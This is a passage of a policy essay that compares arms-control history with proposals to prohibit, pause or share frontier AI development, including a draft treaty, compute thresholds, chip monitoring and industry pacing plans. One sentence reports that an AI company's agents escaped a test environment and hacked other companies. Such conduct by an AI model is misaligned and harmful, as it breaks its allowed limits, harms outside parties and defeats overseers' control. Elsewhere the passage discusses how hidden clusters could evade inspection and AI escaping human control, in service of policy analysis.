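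In February 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty for five years without conditions. Some American experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments had reached no agreement by 5 February 2026, when the treaty expired. The treaty allowed only one extension, so after that date either country could build beyond the ceilings without breaking a rule.

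### When inspection endangers the state that accepts it

Inspection costs little compared with an arms race, yet states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who checks for forbidden weapons also learns other things. A visit to a missile factory may reveal how the permitted missiles work, and a visit to an army base may show where to bomb it. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

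In their model, an agreement with no inspectors, which relies on satellites and spies, can hold only if

d × [p + q × (1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and q is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the agreement's total value to both sides, G is how much better off a successful cheater is than a caught one, k is the cost of the attempt, and d is the weight the parties give to the next round compared with this one. The left-hand side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

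Suppose d is 0.95, p is 0.1, S is 2 and k is 0.2. The agreement then holds if the chance of detection is at least 22 percent when G is 8, or at least 66 percent when G is 16. The more a successful violation would change the balance of power, the better the monitoring must be.

A limit of zero may not be easier to monitor than a higher one. Coe and Vaynman write that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less close monitoring than a limit of zero. Ten hidden bombs would add a tenth to an arsenal of a hundred, but they would make their owner the only nuclear power among states that had given up theirs. John Rhinelander, a legal adviser in the 1972 talks, made a related point in 1987 about the planned ceiling of 6,000 strategic warheads. He said that making sure neither side had 6,001 would be almost impossibly cumbersome, but that a few extra warheads at that level had no military significance.

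A ban thus makes each hidden weapon easier to recognize and more valuable to its owner. Under the INF treaty, the first effect was clearly stronger. Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same targets, so a few hidden SS-20s would have gained the Soviet Union very little. This also helps to explain why the United States could drop its most intrusive demands. If the two countries had tried to abolish all their nuclear weapons, they would have had to search everywhere for hidden ones.

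Iraq is an extreme example of this problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Even a small hidden stock would have mattered, so the inspectors wanted to see everything, including the presidential palaces and the security service that had hidden the weapons programs. But the same service guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam, although it had no weapons left to hide, and that American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. This ban was a hard case because it applied only to Iraq and was enforced mainly by the United States, Iraq's main enemy.

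The INF treaty's negotiators reduced the danger with a sensor. The Americans used it at the gate of the Votkinsk factory to tell the banned missile from the permitted one without opening the container. It gave the inspectors very little other information and did not show how the permitted missile worked.

A wider ban can also make inspection less intrusive, but it requires states to give up more. Between the world wars, states could not agree to limit land and air forces, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production and inspectors would have had to look into all of them. Britain did not want inspectors to discover how small its stocks of weapons were. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could in theory have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a rule without any help, because any vehicle would have been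 a violation, but no government would have given up making motor vehicles to get rid of tanks.

### A total ban that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any action.

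The governments accepted this because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, on advice that they were unreliable in battle and that a nuclear power did not need them to deter an attack. Britain had proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more and which states would not ban without a way to check compliance. The ban on chemical weapons, which does have inspectors, came more than twenty years after the ban on biological ones.

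The convention also banned germs and toxins according to their purpose. It allows types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as making vaccines, and sets no numerical limits. An inspector who found a tank of anthrax would still have had to ask what it was for. Zero was a convenient limit for missiles because one sighting proved a violation, but a sighting isn't proof when the same object may be legal.

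The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program, much of it inside a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheaters and would put at risk the secrets of pharmaceutical companies and of U.S. research on defenses against biological weapons. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security, and the total ban did not ease it, because legitimate laboratories still had secrets to protect. The convention remains in force without inspectors.

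## Proposals to prohibit more powerful AI

People who want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, are asking governments to give up something they may want badly. The governments that renounced biological weapons in 1972 thought the weapons had little military use. Few people think that about advanced AI, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing power for it. Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone, in which case the country that built it would gain nothing.

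### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the American right-wing figure Steve Bannon among the signers. The list has since grown to 71,390 names. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported a poll by the organizers that found 64 percent agreement with the Statement and 5 percent support for the status quo.

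The organizers wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In Schelling's terms, a short public sentence signed by people on both the left and right may help make a ban a focal point. But governments would have to converge on the ban, and they can learn little from the public's signatures about what their rivals will do.

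The Statement calls for a "prohibition", but it sets conditions for ending the halt, which makes it a moratorium. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also called it a moratorium. The proposed halt has the same weakness as the seabed moratorium, because nobody has said who would determine when scientists have reached agreement or which country's public has to approve.

### The draft treaty, article by article

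Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, a group in Berkeley, California, regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The 2026 conference version presents the draft as an example of what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, goes through the draft's fifteen articles.

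Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

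Article III gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either council member can veto its decisions.

Articles II and IV limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
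|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected FLOP in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector on site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the Technical Body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
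| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. By then, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models, but the fourth rule is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

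The middle band is a form of managed sharing in which two inspectors must both approve a request. If each independently approved 90 percent of requests, 81 percent would go ahead, compared with 12 percent under the twenty-member permit treaty imagined earlier. But the inspectors come from rival states, and each has a reason to approve fewer of the other side's requests.

Articles V to VII of the draft deal with hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, and members would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

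Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make those chips. China's own chip industry is growing, though, and Taiwan would probably have to take part without being a formal member.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish work the Technical Body classes as banned. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group essential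 to building the strongest models is probably in the hundreds.

Articles X and XI cover suspected violations. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Any member may ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But both council members must approve each inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To check on each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the suspicion that a refusal would cause.

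Article XII lets a member act against any state or company that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. Sanctions and visa bans normally come first, and the last resort is a cyber or military attack on the hardware. The other members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, and the council reviews it.

States that stay out would also find it hard to buy chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell. Outside states could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members of the fur seal treaty similarly refused to import uncertified skins, but the chip supply gives the founders of an AI treaty much more leverage than the sealskin market gave them.

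The remaining articles provide for tests of new models, amendments by the Executive Council, a review every three years, and withdrawal on twelve months' notice.

### A moratorium that two states could end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest conditions for ending it, including a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems. They also want an established consensus that the methods work, controls against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles includes no test for ending the halt.

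The draft is therefore intended as a moratorium, but it resembles a prohibition because the halt continues by default. If the two council members disagreed about whether the conditions had been met, large training runs would remain illegal the following year. The halt would be as hard for every other member to lift as the Antarctic mining ban, because only the council can amend the agreement.

Leaving the agreement would be easier than leaving the Madrid Protocol, which lets a state withdraw only after a failed amendment. For a year after giving notice, a member would have to accept measures to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The United States and China seem very unlikely to dismantle their data centers before leaving, and the council could not force either to do so because each has a veto.

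Critics also ask why the halt should last so long when AI systems might soon solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve it, and that systems able to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

### Three places to draw the line

A ban on superintelligence is the easiest to state and has the all-or-nothing quality that Schelling looked for, but nobody can see when a developer is getting close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that finished models are also getting harder to test for the abilities that matter in AI research. The ban on biological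 weapons had a similar problem, because an inspector could not have checked compliance by sight.

A limit on training compute is easy to define and can be applied before a model exists, but no particular number stands out as the place to set it. MIRI proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes two thresholds for regulation from the AI company Anthropic, which called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. All three numbers are equally round, so Schelling's question about ten nuclear weapons applies here as well.

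The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban settled a similar argument over numbers by choosing zero. AI negotiators could not do the same, because a limit of zero on training compute would forbid training a speech recognizer or a program that reads X-rays. Any higher limit would favor the developer with the most efficient methods, who would have the best legal model.

The third candidate is a ban on AI that improves AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. A rule that only people may build AI would be easy to remember, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have already begun to automate more of the work of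 building themselves. A strict rule would take away tools that researchers use every day, and a looser one would have to specify how much automation to allow.

A prohibition would also have to say what counts as improving AI. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one that would leave room for safety research, and accept that its boundary is fuzzy.

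A simple model shows how much such a ban might achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies a company's research labor by four, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast with the same chips. A ban would remove that gain. But if the company then doubled the chips it used for experiments, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as before it used AI for research.

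Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had crossed this line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Analysts also disagree about what the report shows. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli, allowing for growth in research compute, puts the share below half.

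### How a fixed threshold loosens

Limiting training compute works well only while powerful models take a lot of compute to train. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. A worldwide ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have permitted much of the year's progress.

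Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone misses some capable models, according to IT之家. He expects the lower threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks its training is more efficient and more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covers most of the year's models, so the largest ones may well have used more. The news is also worse for a limit of 10^26 than for MIRI's limit of 10^24. But it matters for MIRI's draft too, because the same progress would let developers do more with 10^24.

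Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty fixed the limit at 10^24 FLOP and this trend continued, the largest legal run after two years would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. After a little over four years, it would match a 10^26 FLOP run from the treaty's start.

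| Years after the treaty begins | What a legal 10^24 run is worth in original FLOP | Limit needed to keep the original effect | Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

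The last column matters most for inspectors. Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. At the start, its owner would need two years to reach the forbidden level. Four years later, the same cluster could do the equivalent in nine days, and the run would be barely large enough to require a report.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^26 after about seven years rather than four. But the largest runs in the study used only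 10^19 FLOP, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements help mainly in large runs. Results from small models may therefore understate the gains in large runs, while estimates from the largest runs may overstate the gains possible under a low limit.

This is why Scher and colleagues also propose a ban on research, though they call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and another such invention could come with little warning.

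The other remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. The head of the Technical Body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If the two council members disagreed, the limit would stay at 10^24 and better methods would allow a stronger model every year, whereas disagreement in the whaling commission leaves the catch limit at zero, which protects as many whales as before.

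### What inspectors could see, and what they could not

A ban on all AI chips would be simple to inspect, because any chip would be a violation. The draft lets people keep using chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, most of it outside the leading laboratories.

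Under the draft's assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 H100s, or one chip in every 20,000, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A secret run just over the limit might therefore escape notice.

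That alone would not be a disaster, because the limit is well below the level at which the proposal predicts danger with 2025 methods. A training run of 10^26 FLOP finished in 100 days would take about 12,000 H100s, roughly the smallest cluster that intelligence services can find. The low limit leaves a margin for small violations, but the margin shrinks as methods improve.

Inspectors at a declared data center must first distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow cables. They could also use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Military and intelligence data centers would get less intrusive checks, which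 makes them the natural place to hide a forbidden project.

Nobody can yet reliably monitor AI chips from a distance. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner defeat remote monitoring, so inspectors would need to be on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips with controls a capable state could not defeat were two to five years away, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress toward them. Monitoring also requires locating the chips first, because an owner can decline to install a monitoring update.

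Checking what a permitted model is used for is harder still. The paper said it was unclear how difficult this would be, but that it mattered less because the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption now looks wrong. METR estimates that AI caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year, and by Tadepalli's lower estimate it still caused a large part. A state could now obey every training limit while using its permitted models to look for better algorithms.

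The rules on research have a similar gap. Interviews and employment checks can track 5,000 people, but a laboratory needs fewer people if its models do much of the work, and a model in a declared data center would not appear on any list of researchers. The draft also acknowledges that a few people working with ordinary computers on a different approach to AI might go unnoticed.

### The price of the halt and who would enforce it

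Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, cost industry and investors money, and risk exposing secrets. They answer that existing models would stay in use, that narrow applications could continue to improve, and that no government should accept even a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

This argument depends heavily on the 10 percent chance of destruction. Suppose the present world is worth 100, and going ahead either adds a gain or destroys everything. With a 10 percent chance of destruction, going ahead is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds about 11. With a chance of one in a thousand, a gain of about 0.1 is enough. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task.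 That is a large share, but most respondents gave a lower figure. The comparison also assumes that a halt would be permanent. A halt that ended after twenty years would sacrifice only the gains lost during that time.

The second objection is that somebody would cheat or stay out. The proposal estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing more powerful AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, others might catch up in a couple of years. It therefore includes export controls and the threat of force. Because the chips would still exist, a member that openly broke the agreement might need little time to build a dangerous system. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI. The proposal favors keeping the chips and gathering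 them in known places, where other states could disable them.

That reply works best against small states. Few governments would bomb a data center in the United States or China, and a council that acts by consensus could not condemn either of them. The agreement would last between those two only as long as each preferred it to a race.

Others object to the powers that enforcement would give governments, which would register chips, monitor training and keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a group of perhaps ten people or fewer could control an obedient superintelligence and hold power that nobody could take away. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

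The draft offers less to states outside the council. Two countries would set the limits, approve inspections and choose any new council members, while other states would accept rules they could not amend or veto. The proposal justifies this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can act quickly. It predicts that most states would join under the influence of the two powers. The fur seal treaty won the consent of Canada and Japan by giving them a fixed share of the skins. The draft offers other states security and supervised access to chips, but does not guarantee how many chips they would get.

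Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they do not expect governments to adopt it in one step. MIRI sketches a path in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. Governments could take most of these early steps without deciding whether they wanted a halt.

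## Proposals to allocate or pace AI development

MIRI's draft treaty would stop large training runs everywhere without guaranteeing any country a share of the remaining computing power. A government that refused those terms might accept a limit that left it some right to keep building. Such allocated development rights would resemble catch quotas, because each party could develop AI systems up to an agreed amount or in an agreed order. No group of states has negotiated such rights. The United States tried to impose a set of them in 2025, and researchers have designed others. In 2026, the heads of AI companies proposed slowing everyone down without allocating development rights.

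### Chips, training runs, turns or one project

Hardware is the easiest thing to divide. A treaty could cap the AI chips each party owns, as New START capped the warheads the United States and Russia could deploy. Inspectors could count chips without judging what the chips were doing, if someone had tracked them from the factory. But chips differ, so the parties would need a common unit, which could go wrong as the blue whale unit did. Two chips may do the same number of operations per second, but if one exchanges data with other chips much faster, it is far better for training large models. Each party would buy whichever chip the conversion table undervalued.

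The parties could divide training runs instead. Each might carry out two runs a year of up to 10^26 FLOP each, for example, and use its chips as it liked the rest of the time. This would interfere less with ordinary business, but inspectors would have to tell training from other work. Each country would also need its own share, because developers drawing on a single worldwide total would hurry to start their runs before others used it up, as the whaling fleets did.

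Taking turns might suit two countries that cannot agree on a split. One trains a more powerful model while the other waits, then they swap. If each turn lasts a year and doubles the abilities of the country that takes it, the first country is ahead by a factor of two every other year, and the second catches up but never leads. Giving the second country two turns in a row would correct this, if the first country kept its promise to spend a year behind.

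In a joint project, the parties would divide votes, costs and access to the results rather than the capacity itself.

### The American chip quotas of January 2025

The closest thing to a worldwide allocation was a U.S. export regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

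| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No limit |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s or the equivalent per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
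| Third | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the limit. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 H100s in a second-tier country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

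Every second-tier country had the same basic cap regardless of population. This allowed India one chip for about every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule. Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the caps on second-tier countries, warning that they would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected because 17 of the 27 EU members were in the second tier. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted the exemption for small orders tightened.

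On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Reuters reported the same week that the administration was preparing to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The rule's basic cap would have allowed the country 50,000 over three years.

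Because one state imposed the rule, its failure is weak evidence about whether governments could negotiate shares. The United States set no limit on itself and dropped the rule without consulting anyone, much as strong states did in Krasner's account of radio broadcasting. Other countries' reactions are better evidence of how governments would respond to a small quota. Even friendly governments resented the tier they were assigned, and the Emirates did better by bargaining for an exception.

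### Pooling the chips

A more ambitious design would put most of the world's frontier computing capacity under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Its members would concentrate that capacity at a few guarded sites, starting with the largest existing training centers. AI research above a set compute threshold could take place only under the organization's supervision. The threshold would fall as training methods became more efficient, so more research would have to move into the organization.

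The IOCCR would be modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, through which six countries that had recently been at war put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It would have a similarly strong executive, which a parliament could dismiss. The IOCCR could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. Member states would run approved models on monitored chips. Later they would regain control of more chips, under quotas that took account of population and need.

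Stopping work would be easier under the IOCCR than under most treaties. A minority of members, illustratively 30 percent, or twelve states out of forty, could switch off computing sites remotely. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, a veto could protect a suspected violator. The IOCCR's sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a single state could destroy one without killing many people.

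Much of this depends on hardware that nobody has yet built, because a government that physically holds today's chips could probably disable a remote switch. The order of events is also awkward for the United States, which has the most chips to pool. It would give up control of most of its advanced chips before learning how many it would get back.

A similar problem defeated an American plan for atomic energy. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began, and neither government would act first.

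### One laboratory for everyone

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would fund it together, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still make narrow AI products. The fur seal treaty similarly combined a ban with shares. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not address whether governments would agree to their proposal.

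People often compare such a laboratory to CERN, the European center for particle physics near Geneva. CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, have one vote each and publish the results. On those terms, the United States would pay about a quarter of the costs of a worldwide AI laboratory and China about a sixth. If the laboratory had a hundred members, the two countries together would have 2 percent of the votes.

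CERN's members accept equal votes partly because controlling its experiments gives nobody much power. A joint AI laboratory would produce something that every member could use against the others. Publishing its best model would also give it to the people the moratorium is meant to stop, and a member that secretly copied the model could leave with most of what the project had achieved. Members would therefore have to use the model through a supervised service, and they would fight over who supervised it. Haydn Belfield has proposed a US-led project limited to American allies, which would make agreement easier but leave China outside as a competitor.

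The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let several laboratories continue developing AI. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, presents the group's recommendation, Plan A, in which the United States and China begin to act together in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a verified agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

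Plan A combines a ban with sharing, because it would forbid rapid, runaway self-improvement by AI but permit slower development. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. That gives other countries a better reason to join than MIRI's draft does.

### The pacing plans of 2026

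A common speed limit on AI development is easier to propose than a division, because nobody has to specify shares. It still has a distributive effect, since the leader stays ahead if every developer slows down equally.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reported 1,224 signers, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they included senior executives. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

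Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each lab would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had made OpenAI pause its training.

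In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the laboratories to agree on a pace among themselves. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

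*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. The new element was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer finished a much stronger model, during which it could not use that model to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

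Anthropic immediately adopted its own wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company was willing to wait only 14 days, rather than 60, while its competitors were free to go faster.

The wait would delay AI progress less than it appears to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled the rule and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. While a new model waits, the previous one, which is only slightly worse, continues doing research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation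 of AI research by about two months. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The two analyses agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model, but their estimates would have to be badly wrong for a wait of this length to gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to use all their chips to run existing models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated research passes a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. Either policy would cost companies less than leaving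 data centers idle, because they could still sell what the chips produced.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the rules and that the plan did not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection to mandatory audits if the law applies to small developers. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with much greater abilities and so would not delay a start-up adapting a small model. A wait could still help the incumbents by slowing a challenger about to pass them.

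Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed, on the same day, shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Each laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. VandeHei and Allen noted that the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

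### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An American law would not slow Chinese developers. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter, so a domestic slowdown would need a deal with China. He would pause AI research at once to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but would keep export controls on chips.

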